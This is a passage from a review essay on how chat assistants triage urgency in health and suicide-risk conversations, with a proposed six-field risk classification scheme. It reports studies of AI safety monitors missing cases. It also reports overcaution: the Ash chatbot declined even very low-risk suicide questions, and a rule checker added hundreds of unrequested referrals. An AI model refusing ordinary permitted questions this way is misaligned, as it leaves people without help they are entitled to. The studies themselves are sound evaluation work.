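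| Farinhas and colleagues | Self-harm, violence | Imminent or not | None | User or identifiable others | Probability of "unsafe" | Left to the developer |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Self-harm, psychosis | None published | None published | User | None published | Descriptions of good replies |
| Bolpagni and colleagues | Self-harm, violence, psychosis, addiction | Priority order only | None | User or others | None | One for each area |
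| Steenstra and Bickmore | Self-harm, violence, psychosis | Immediate or potential | Change from baseline | User or others | None | For immediate risk |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Self-harm, violence, psychosis, substance use, some physical decline | Four deadlines | None | User, others or dependants | Self-rated, nearly always "high" | Assessment by the deadline |

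## How well do chat assistants judge urgency when tested?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, began the first independent test of how it judged urgency. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Newspapers widely repeated that figure, but it is based on narrow evidence.

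The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They then varied four details in each of the 60 vignettes: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether there was a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether somebody else had commented on the symptoms. Each detail had two settings, which gives $2^4 = 16$ conditions per vignette and 960 responses. The product used GPT-5 mini in its thinking mode.

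For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four urgency levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers using clinical guidelines, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.90. They accepted a single level for half the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the rest.

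When a case had only one correct urgency level, ChatGPT Health chose it in 35% of responses for non-urgent cases, 93% for cases that could wait weeks, 77% for cases that needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and 48% for emergencies. In the other 33 of the 64 emergency responses, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Those 64 responses came from only two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health got the asthma attack wrong in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis wrong in 5 of 32. It made no such errors in a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies but struggled when the danger depended on how the illness would develop. In the asthma case, it mentioned an early sign of failing breathing but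 discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

ChatGPT Health was correct on 66% of the vignettes that had one right answer. No nurses took the same test, but the Swiss nurses in an earlier section were correct on about 60% of standard teaching cases, which used five urgency levels and different patients.

### What the press got wrong

ChatGPT Health over-triaged 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases (65%). It mostly suggested an ordinary appointment and sent none of these patients to the emergency room, as Healthcare Brew (2026) correctly noted. Futurism's *Grok, Am I Sick?* wrongly reported that it had sent them there. Suggesting an appointment may also be less of an error than it looks. Over-triage was 95% when the vignette gave only symptoms and 34% when it included test results. For one patient with a sore throat, the physicians kept the answer "stay at home"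 even in the version without the negative test for a bacterial infection, where suggesting a test seems reasonable.

Press accounts also misread the effect of a friend or relative's comment. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, ChatGPT Health's answer shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a comment and 32 of 240 with one. The plain odds ratio is

$$\frac{32/208}{8/232} \approx 4.5$$

The published figure of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. Some of the comments were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, so the figure does not support Futurism's reading that ChatGPT Health was almost 12 times as likely to play symptoms down. Thirty of the 32 shifts after a comment stayed within the range the physicians accepted, and comments had no significant effect where only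 one level was right. A friend's "it's nothing serious" can therefore change the advice in a borderline case, but the study gives little reason to think it would make ChatGPT Health miss a clear emergency.

The under-triage rate was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients. Given the margin of error, the true rate for Black patients could be anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients, so the test can't rule out a gap like the one Sax and colleagues found among nurses.

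### Crisis banners

ChatGPT Health could also show a banner with a link to the American crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again with two versions of each and 16 conditions, and saw the banner in only 4 of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario, a 27-year-old man has had suicidal thoughts for weeks and has thought of a method. The banner appeared all 16 times when he described only his symptoms. When he added that his blood tests were normal, which has no bearing on his risk of suicide, it never appeared.

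Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls ChatGPT Health's alert banners "inverted relative to clinical risk" and says they failed when users described specific plans. But the vignettes describe thoughts of a method (question 3 on the Columbia screener), not a plan (question 5), and the claim of inversion depends on a handful of scenarios. The inconsistency is much harder to dispute, since the same man got the banner every time in one version of his case and never in the other. In both versions, ChatGPT Health told him to see a professional within 24 to 48 hours, a level of urgency the physicians accepted. Its judgement of urgency was acceptable but the banner was unreliable, so developers need to test the two separately.

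### How the answer format changes the result

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argues that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Under the test prompt, it had to choose an urgency level even if it would normally ask a question first.

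In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this objection. They gave the 60 vignettes to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They changed the wording, the answer format, or both, and kept the medical facts the same.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
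|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| A patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| A patient's own words | One of four letters | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The format barely affected overall accuracy, but it tripled the measured under-triage of emergencies. In free text, a typical reply to the ketoacidosis case without test results told the patient to check their blood sugar, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they couldn't check. Two AI judges had to convert that reply to a letter on a scale that jumps from "now" to "within 24 to 48 hours", so they scored "today" as the less urgent level. Every free-text miss in the emergency vignettes was of this kind. A scale with a same-day level would have distinguished this advice from advice to be seen within 24 to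 48 hours.

Free-text answers don't always score worse than letter answers. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department, the correct choice, in 4 of 25 runs when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, and both Claude models were right every time in either format. So no simple correction would convert a letter score into a free-text score.

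These results undermine the 52% figure, but they don't show that the models judge urgency well. All six models still struggled with the asthma attack when given only the symptoms, sending the patient to the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt and in none with free text. The physician who checked the scoring thought a less urgent level was right for this patient, while the three Mount Sinai physicians had called it an emergency, so some of the measured error is a disagreement between doctors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also didn't test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, or its banners.

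By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text replies made the urgency depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked a direct question. A test that stops after one reply can't show how the model would have used the answer.

### Later models

OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant, by then the free default, performs about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). Outside tests of later models still find missed emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) covers questions about breathing problems and lungs. Among 50 responses to high-risk scenarios, the number under-triaged was 4 for ChatGPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the exact triage level only 77% of the time but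 had a weighted kappa of 0.92. Both figures are close to those for the nurses in the Belgian study.

Choosing the right urgency level is only part of a good reply. In *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026), ChatGPT under-triaged in 10% of responses, Gemini in 16% and the Chinese assistant Doubao in 22%. When the case called for a crisis response, only 12 of ChatGPT's 30 replies contained everything the researchers required, compared with 8 for Gemini and 4 for Doubao.

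### When members of the public do the asking

In all of these tests, the model received a complete description of the case. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when ordinary people have to describe the case themselves. In 2024 they recruited 1,298 British adults and asked each to imagine being in up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

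| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

After talking to these models, participants named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming relevant conditions. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

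The table shows one point where information was lost, between the user and the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user began with an incomplete description, and in 9 of those 16 the user never added any symptoms. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers.

About as much information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were right, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

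The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more or less fully. The models are also old. Newer ones that ask more questions could recover some of the missing details, but the second loss would remain unless the reply made one recommendation stand out. For triage, that suggests telling the user where to go and how soon before listing possible causes.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users chose the right level of care 57% of the time, compared with 43% for people, and the scenarios that were hard for them were only weakly related to the ones that were hard for people. Scores on medical exam questions predicted the human results no better.

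### Thirty questions about suicide

In a narrower test, Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research organisation, and colleagues had clinicians sort 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, from very low to very high, and put each question to three chatbots 100 times (HealthDay, 2025). They counted how often each chatbot gave a direct answer. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) identify the models as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in their review of the field, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*

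ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions directly, and no chatbot answered the very high-risk ones. The chatbots didn't reliably distinguish between the risk levels in the middle. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time, while the chatbots often hesitated to answer questions from people looking for therapy. Gemini was far less likely than the others to answer at all.

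*Beyond Simulations*, most of whose authors work for the maker of the mental health chatbot Ash, repeats the test on newer models. GPT-5 followed the clinicians' ratings fairly well, directly answering all the very low-risk questions, 62% of the medium-risk ones, 34% of the high-risk ones and none at the top level. GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions (79%) more often than medium-risk ones (69%). Ash answered none of the high-risk questions, but it also answered only 5% of the very low-risk ones, so it was cautious about the whole subject and barely distinguished between risk levels.

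This test covers what a chatbot should withhold. It shows little about triage because the clinicians rated questions rather than the people asking them. A man who is in danger tonight might ask for national suicide statistics, and a novelist in no danger might ask something that no chatbot should answer. Refusing to answer the man wouldn't help him unless the chatbot also asked how he was.

Elbarbary and colleagues conclude that chatbots judge suicide risk adequately when it is very low or very high, but fail at the levels in between. Two of the studies in their review are evidence against this. In one, an early version of ChatGPT consistently underestimated the risk of a suicide attempt. In the other, which used cases about military veterans, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini, taken together, rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high, and GPT-4o recommended hospital for everyone.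 Those models are old too, but the pattern resembles ChatGPT Health's, with answers drifting towards the middle of the scale.

### Conversations that get worse

The largest simulated test, in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), follows users as they deteriorate. It started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm. GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and wrote the users' messages so that each person moved through three to five clinical stages. Replies came from GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 27B and Euryale, which people often use for role play, and the test produced 157,054 turns. GPT-5 mini judged whether each reply after the opening messages made harm more likely, less likely or neither.

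GPT-5's replies made harm less likely 87% of the time on average, compared with 57% for Gemma, 44% for Llama and 26% for Euryale. Across the four models, replies were best on depression and suicide and worst on violence, addiction and psychosis. In one scenario, a 16-year-old girl believes a company has killed her AI companion and describes shoving her father into a table. Only GPT-5's reply improved the situation.

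Over the first four stages, the models did worst with early signs. GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose from 76% in the first stage to 93% in the fourth, presumably because people in the later stages say more plainly what is wrong. An assistant that notices danger only in the later stages has missed the period when a response could wait until the next day. Only the violence scenarios had a fifth, most extreme stage, where the average across the models was even lower. GPT-5's share of helpful replies was 92% in that stage, but Llama's fell to 22% and Euryale's to 7%.

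The study is better evidence of which situations assistants handle badly than of how often they do so, and its percentages deserve little weight. The users' messages were written in advance, so a user kept getting worse however good the replies were. The judge was given a description of the scenario but not the earlier conversation, although one of its tasks was to penalise replies that missed an escalating pattern. It also belonged to the same model family as the best-scoring model. Bean and colleagues' results give further reason not to treat simulated users as real ones.

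### What a sound test needs

Repeating a case many times can't replace having many cases. If $n$ responses come in groups of $m$ about the same scenario, and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses within a group, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. For ChatGPT Health's emergencies, $n$ is 64 and $m$ is 32. With a correlation of 0.5, the 64 responses are worth about four cases, and the real correlation looks higher than that. McBain's high-risk category has the same weakness, since it contains only five questions.

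Repeated tests are still necessary because they reveal inconsistency. If an assistant recognises a particular emergency nine times out of ten, testing it once has a 10% chance of catching a failure, while testing it ten times has a 65% chance of catching at least one. The repeats should include different wordings of the same facts, given what happened to the two people with the same headache.

A test also has to report under-triage and over-triage separately at each level. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% overall accuracy for six models, but half of its cases were emergencies, so a program that sent every case to the emergency department would have scored 50% without missing an emergency. A tool can also do well on one type of error and poorly on the other. The tool in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters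 and Physician Review* met its target for over-triage but missed its targets for under-triage.

A test should let the assistant write its own reply and ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's answers, which avoids relying on a simulated user. A good script would hold back some facts until the assistant asks. For example, a woman might write only that she has a bad headache, and reveal that it came on within seconds if the assistant asks how it started. Clinicians could then score whether the assistant asked, and how soon she would get care if she followed its final advice. The clinicians should also report their disagreements. The two AI judges in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study disagreed on 11.5% of free-text replies to the patient-style messages, and some of those disagreements were about what the right care was.

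Scripted tests can't show whether a real person would volunteer the important symptom or act on the advice, so some tests need human participants, as in Bean and colleagues' experiment, and others need to follow actual users. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* describes a study in which 53% of the patients whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. They may have ignored the advice, gone elsewhere or got better, and each explanation would call for a different change to the tool.

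*Beyond Simulations* reports one of the few audits of real conversations, using a random sample of 20,000 from Ash. A language model flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-injury. Ash's separate safety classifier had caught 456 of these, and clinicians read the rest and confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. Ash's replies had included crisis contacts in 77 of those cases, but not in the other three, which involved self-injury.

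The three missed cases are a minimum, because no clinician read the 19,200 conversations that the language model hadn't flagged. Flagging a conversation took one positive result in four runs in the first half of the audit but three in the second, so the absence of misses in the second half is weaker evidence that none occurred. Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would help, but the sample would have to be large. If clinicians read 1,000 and found no missed cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or about 58 among the 19,200. The audit also recorded only whether users received crisis contacts, not how soon they needed help or whether they got it.

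## How should an assistant classify a risk signal?

No scheme that developers or researchers use both covers all five risk domains and gives every urgency level a deadline. The scheme proposed below is meant to do both. Its parts come from clinical triage, threat assessment and tests of chatbots, but nobody has tested the combination. An assistant that noticed a risk signal would fill in six fields.

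| Field | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Risk domain | Self-harm, violence, intoxication, psychosis, medical illness (as many as apply) |
| Urgency level | Emergency now, same day, within days, no deadline |
| Who is in danger | The user, someone else, both, unknown |
| Timing | Past, present, planned (with the date) |
| Certainty | For each important fact: stated, implied, unknown |
| Ability to act on advice | Can act alone, needs someone's help, unknown |

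### What each field prevents

People in danger often have more than one problem, so the assistant should be able to record several risk domains at once. A man who has injured himself while drunk may need stitches and someone to stay with him, and he may be hard to wake in an hour. An assistant that recorded only self-harm could overlook his wound or his intoxication.

The urgency level decides what happens next, so raters need to apply it consistently. Four levels seem workable. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists independently sorted 20 posts into four tiers of suicide risk. Their kappas were 0.94 to 0.96, and they never differed by more than one tier. Twenty posts is a small sample, though, and a single psychiatrist labelled the other 496. Finer scales are harder to use. In *SuiChat-CN* (2026), Qiu and colleagues had such trouble getting consistent labels on an 11-level suicide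 scale that they used only two levels for their final evaluation.

Each level also needs an action attached to it. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) tested eight models on disclosures of suicidal thoughts from three datasets. When the prompt included a label classifying the disclosure, the models refused less often, but their replies were no less risky. When it included a protocol that clinicians had developed, the replies became less risky in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

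Recording who is in danger helps to tell a victim from an attacker. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that the company sends the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to human reviewers, who may refer an imminent threat to the police. The company does not refer self-harm cases to the police. If a woman wrote that her former husband waits outside her office, and her messages were labeled only "violence", they could go to those reviewers.

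The timing field keeps old events from looking like current ones. It adds "planned" and a date to Byun and colleagues' "past" and "ongoing" labels, because a plan's date affects its urgency.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots are poor at rating their own certainty. The certainty field therefore records whether the user has stated a fact, implied it or not mentioned it, which is easier to check. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) offers some support for this approach. It measured agreement between AI judges scoring medical answers for risk. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.53 and 0.71 for four categories with clear cues in the wording, including urgency, but only 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-risk medicines, which required clinical judgement. Recording which facts are unknown also helps the assistant choose its next question.

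The last field covers whether the person can act on advice. "Call an ambulance" works for most people with chest pain, but it may not work for someone who is too drunk to give an address, who believes the paramedics are part of a plot against them, or who is in the same room as the person hurting them. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots in conversations with simulated teenagers, checks whether the chatbot suggests a feasible route to protection when someone else may be harming the young person. An assistant can't suggest a feasible route unless it knows what could prevent the person from taking it.

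### The case for fewer fields

Six fields may be too many. Farinhas and colleagues sort each user message into one of only three classes, partly so that people will interpret the classes consistently. They also use small models, because large reasoning models are too slow and expensive to check every message as it arrives.

People tend to agree most on simple questions. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), two clinicians sorted 1,800 simulated messages into crisis and non-crisis with a kappa of 0.99. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two trainee clinical psychologists rated 94 messages, with a kappa of 0.79 for the type of problem but 0.51 for its exact severity. Models have similar difficulty with graded labels. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) compared five labels for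 each passage in British police logs. "None" was very stable, while "weak", "moderate" and "strong" varied more.

The kappa of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the non-crisis messages concerned things like appointments, billing and diet, which few people would mistake for a crisis. Coders can also agree well when there are many categories. For *OnCoCo 1.0* (2025), trained coders sorted counselling messages into 66 categories with a kappa of 0.84, although they agreed more on easy categories such as greetings than on subtle ones.

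Each extra field is still another chance to make a mistake. Szoke (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, describes ASTRA, an AI monitor that checks conversations for eight kinds of problem. ASTRA was right 91% to 100% of the time on each kind, but it made at least one error in 22 of 100 conversations. Szoke concludes that errors don't accumulate substantially. However, if the errors on the eight checks were independent of one another, the expected share of conversations with an error would be

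$$1 - (0.97 \times 0.98 \times 1.00 \times 0.96 \times 0.98 \times 0.99 \times 0.94 \times 0.91) \approx 24\%$$

The errors therefore accumulated almost as fast as independent errors would. Six-field records would probably contain mistakes fairly often, so a developer should check which mistakes change the urgency level and worry less about the rest.

Working in two steps answers the objection about speed. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) ran a small classifier on every message and passed only the flagged ones to a reasoning model, which weeded out figures of speech and past events with no sign of current risk. An assistant could likewise screen every message quickly and fill in the six fields only for those it flags. Their classifier covers only self-harm and harm to others, so the assistant's screen would need to be broader,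 because a message about a heart attack would never get a record if the screen missed it.

### Rules for combining the fields

1. **The most urgent domain sets the level.** The assistant judges each domain separately and doesn't add or average the results.
2. **Intoxication or confusion can raise the level.** If there is a risk signal in another domain, either one raises the level by one step.
3. **Uncertainty leads first to a question.** The assistant raises the level for a missing fact only if the user doesn't answer or the answer is worrying.
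4. **Only new information lowers the level.** A change of subject doesn't.

The first rule is that the most urgent feature determines the level, as in the Victorian mental health scale. The two trainees in Lyu and colleagues' study settled on a similar rule. Any one of four crisis signals puts a message at the top level, and otherwise its level is the higher of two grades, one for distress and one for how badly the person is functioning. If both grades are raised, the reply should be stronger, but the level stays the same. Averaging would do worse, because it would rate a user with chest pain, mild anxiety and a slight hangover as moderately urgent. Adding could turn three minor troubles into an emergency.

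The second rule makes an exception because drinking changes how dangerous the other problem is. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe after two glasses of wine stays at "no deadline" because there is no other risk signal to raise. The size of the increase, one step, is a guess that would need testing. Sudden confusion also counts as a possible medical emergency, whatever else the person has written.

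The third rule avoids a problem that Lyu and colleagues measured. They built a checker for chatbot replies that treated every unknown fact as the worst case, and ran it on replies to 500 borderline health prompts that most of a panel of safety models had judged harmless. It blocked 80 replies, added a referral to a professional to 364 and left 56 unchanged. Nearly all the added referrals were for prompts that didn't show how distressed or impaired the person was. If the checker had treated unknowns as absent, it would have blocked 24 replies. Sending every prompt with an unknown to a human reviewer would have required 431 reviews.

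The trainees chose to keep the cautious setting after seeing these figures, but Lyu and colleagues have no evidence that it catches crises the alternatives would miss. Their checker also processed one message at a time and couldn't ask questions, so it relied on assumptions that a chat assistant may be able to settle by asking the user one question.

The assistant must give urgent advice before asking the question if what the user has already written is enough to classify the risk as "emergency now", or if the user might lose consciousness before answering.

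Under the fourth rule, the risk level can fall as well as rise. If a father writes that he could murder his son, then explains that he is angry about the car and would never touch the boy, his explanation is a reason to lower the level. Asking for a recipe instead would not be a reason to lower it, because that leaves the earlier message unexplained.

### Objections to the rules

Repeated questions could drive people away, especially those who came to a chatbot because they were tired of assessments. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 150 conversations each, in which the user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then kept refusing outside help. It counted how many refusals each chatbot received before it stopped recommending such help. The most advanced models appeared at both ends of the range. The study measured the chatbots' behaviour,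 so it can't show how many real people would have left the conversation.

Asking nothing can also harm the user. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, invited users to continue the conversation in only 14% of its replies, and that invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. A person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts could reasonably take the lack of an invitation as a sign that they shouldn't say more.

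A workable limit is for the assistant to ask one question at a time, and only if the possible answers would lead to different risk levels. For example, it has no reason to ask a woman with crushing chest pain to rate the pain from 1 to 10, since she needs an ambulance whatever her answer. Clinicians in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) suggested a sequence that fits this limit, asking first whether the person has a plan and then whether they have attempted suicide in this way before. One clinician also described asking people to rate their intent from 1 to 5, where 5 means an attempt is under way. If the user says they don't want more questions, the assistant should stop and set the level from what it knows.

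Another problem with the first rule is that it multiplies false alarms. If an assistant screens for five domains and each screen wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently of the others, it flags $1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$ of them. Asking a question first makes most of these alarms less harmful, but a question in response to one harmless message in 20 would still be a nuisance, so each screen would need a specificity well above 99%.

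Someone who plans to attack a colleague has good reason to lie and say the threat was a joke, so a denial should lower the risk level only if it fits the rest of the conversation. For example, the student who wrote goodbye letters last week should stay at the same level even if she denies any intent.

### Four messages classified

These four messages are invented:

- **Chest pressure:** "There's been a weird pressure in my chest for the last hour. It's nothing. What's good for heartburn?"
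- **Drinking:** "way too much wine tonight, honestly would rather not wake up tomorrow"
- **Neighbours:** "The people next door are poisoning me. They'll be dealt with tonight."
- **Novelist:** "In chapter nine my character has lost everything. How would her sister notice her despair?"

| | Chest pressure | Drinking | Neighbours | Novelist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Medical illness | Self-harm, intoxication | Violence, possible psychosis, possible medical illness | None |
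| Who is in danger | User | User | Neighbours and user | Nobody real |
| Timing | Present | Present | Planned for tonight | None |
| Certainty | Symptom stated, cause unknown | Wish and drinking stated, intent unknown | Target and time stated, violence implied | Fiction stated |
| Ability to act on advice | Probably, if persuaded | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| **Urgency level** | **Emergency now** | **Same day** | **Emergency now** | **No deadline** |
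| Added sentence | "It's where a football hit me this morning, and it only hurts when I press on it." | "I've taken something else as well." | "The landlord is coming at six to sort it out with all of us." | "I gave her the thoughts I've been having every night." |
| **New level** | **Same day** | **Emergency now** | **Same day** | **Within days, after a question** |

The first writer's "it's nothing" is an opinion about the cause, and people having heart attacks often think the same. The pressure has continued for an hour, which is enough to treat it as an emergency, and the assistant should say so before asking about breathlessness or sweating. For the second writer, the football makes a bruise far more likely, so a same-day check would probably do if they are breathing normally and otherwise feel well.

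The second message might be a joke about tomorrow's hangover. Taken literally, it expresses a wish to be dead but no plan, which would rate "within days" if the person were sober. Drinking raises the urgency one step, so the person needs help tonight. The assistant should ask directly whether they are thinking about suicide and whether they have taken anything besides wine. In the same message, it should suggest getting a sober person to stay with them, since they may fall asleep before they reply. If they have taken something else, it is an emergency under the poison centres' rule on deliberate exposures.

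In the third message, the assistant doesn't need to decide whether the neighbours are guilty. The writer fears specific people, has chosen tonight, and uses words that most readers would take as a threat. If the poisoning is real, the writer may also need medical help, so the assistant should ask about symptoms as well as what "dealt with" means. The landlord's visit gives the words a peaceful meaning and lowers the level, but only to "same day", because the writer still believes someone is poisoning them. They may not trust a doctor, so it would help to know whether they trust a relative or friend.

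The novelist has asked an ordinary question about fiction, and the assistant should answer it. Checking on everyone who writes about despair would annoy thousands of writers for each person it helped. With the added sentence, the thoughts become the writer's own, and the assistant should ask whether they include suicide. The "within days" classification is provisional, because a plan for tonight would make this an emergency too. An assistant that kept treating the conversation as fiction would repeat the Qwen model's mistake in *DelusionEval*.

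### One message, a conversation or a history

Saltz and Leibowicz write that a company could judge a single message, a conversation, a series of conversations, an account, or signals from outside the chat. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues classify individual messages, which is fast and reveals little about the person. But the novelist's added sentence would be hard to interpret without the message before it.

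Clinicians agree more when they classify whole conversations than when they classify single messages. Areias and colleagues had five psychologists label 662 simulated conversations as safe, self-harm or harm to others. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.79 for conversations and 0.60 for single messages, largely because the psychologists differed on when the danger began. Where two or more of them saw a risk, they placed its start at the same message in 61% of conversations and more than one message apart in 25%.

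Their system's sensitivity was likewise 92% for conversations but only 57% for messages. The conversation figure counts a late flag as a success, although the person may have left by then. In 55 of the 264 conversations that at least one psychologist considered unsafe, the system raised its first flag two or more messages late. A developer should therefore report both figures and the length of the delay.

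Szoke classifies whole conversations. Three clinicians wrote 100 conversations, most of them 15 to 60 turns long, and made about half of the risky behaviour subtle. ASTRA gave each full transcript to a version of GPT-5 and asked whether each of eight problems was present. Four concerned the user, such as thoughts of self-harm, and four concerned the AI therapist, such as a poor response to those thoughts. ASTRA found every user who expressed thoughts of self-harm, with no false alarms, but caught only 74% of the therapist's poor responses to them.

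Those results are promising, but the human coders worked from the same written definitions as ASTRA. Their agreement shows that both could apply the definitions, but it doesn't show that the definitions are right. ASTRA also read finished transcripts and recorded no urgency level, so its task was closer to auditing than to triage. Szoke says the findings don't mean ASTRA is ready for real use.

The assistant should judge each new message in the context of the whole conversation and update a single record. One message can be enough to identify an emergency, as with the man who has decided to act tonight, but slower dangers require a pattern across messages. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for risky behaviour in 6,237 chatbot replies from *DelusionEval*'s conversations and found that it tended to recur in the next reply and to appear alongside other risky behaviour. The paper treats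 a single detection as insufficient evidence of psychological harm and repeated detections as more informative.

Some patterns span several conversations. If a user writes on Tuesday about wanting to die, and in a later conversation asks how to rehome a much-loved dog by Friday, the assistant should ask how they are.

OpenAI's safety summaries are meant for such cases. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes them as short, factual notes about earlier safety-relevant context, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI says that it keeps the notes for a limited but unspecified time and that ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not record that a user mentioned chest pain the day before.

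OpenAI tested the May updates on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, and reports these increases in safe replies:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

Only the second row concerns risks that span separate conversations, the problem the summaries address. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is hard to know how many failures remain. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

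A mistaken note can do more harm than a mistaken reply because it carries over into later conversations. If a summary recorded the novelist as suicidal, or the woman with the threatening former husband as violent, the assistant might misread that user's later questions. A note should therefore keep the certainty field and the date, and record whether the user stated the danger or the assistant inferred it. It should also expire. The Columbia screener counts suicidal behaviour as recent for three months, which could be the upper limit until someone tests a better one.

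Users also lose some privacy when an assistant remembers what they say. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which is separate from the safety summaries, and found that 28% of the stored memories contained personal data as European law defines it and 52% contained psychological information. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that ChatGPT had made about 95% of 7,051 memory updates without the user asking. OpenAI may keep a copy of even a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety, according to its page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. People who know this may say less about suicide or drugs, and the assistant would then have fewer risk signals to classify.

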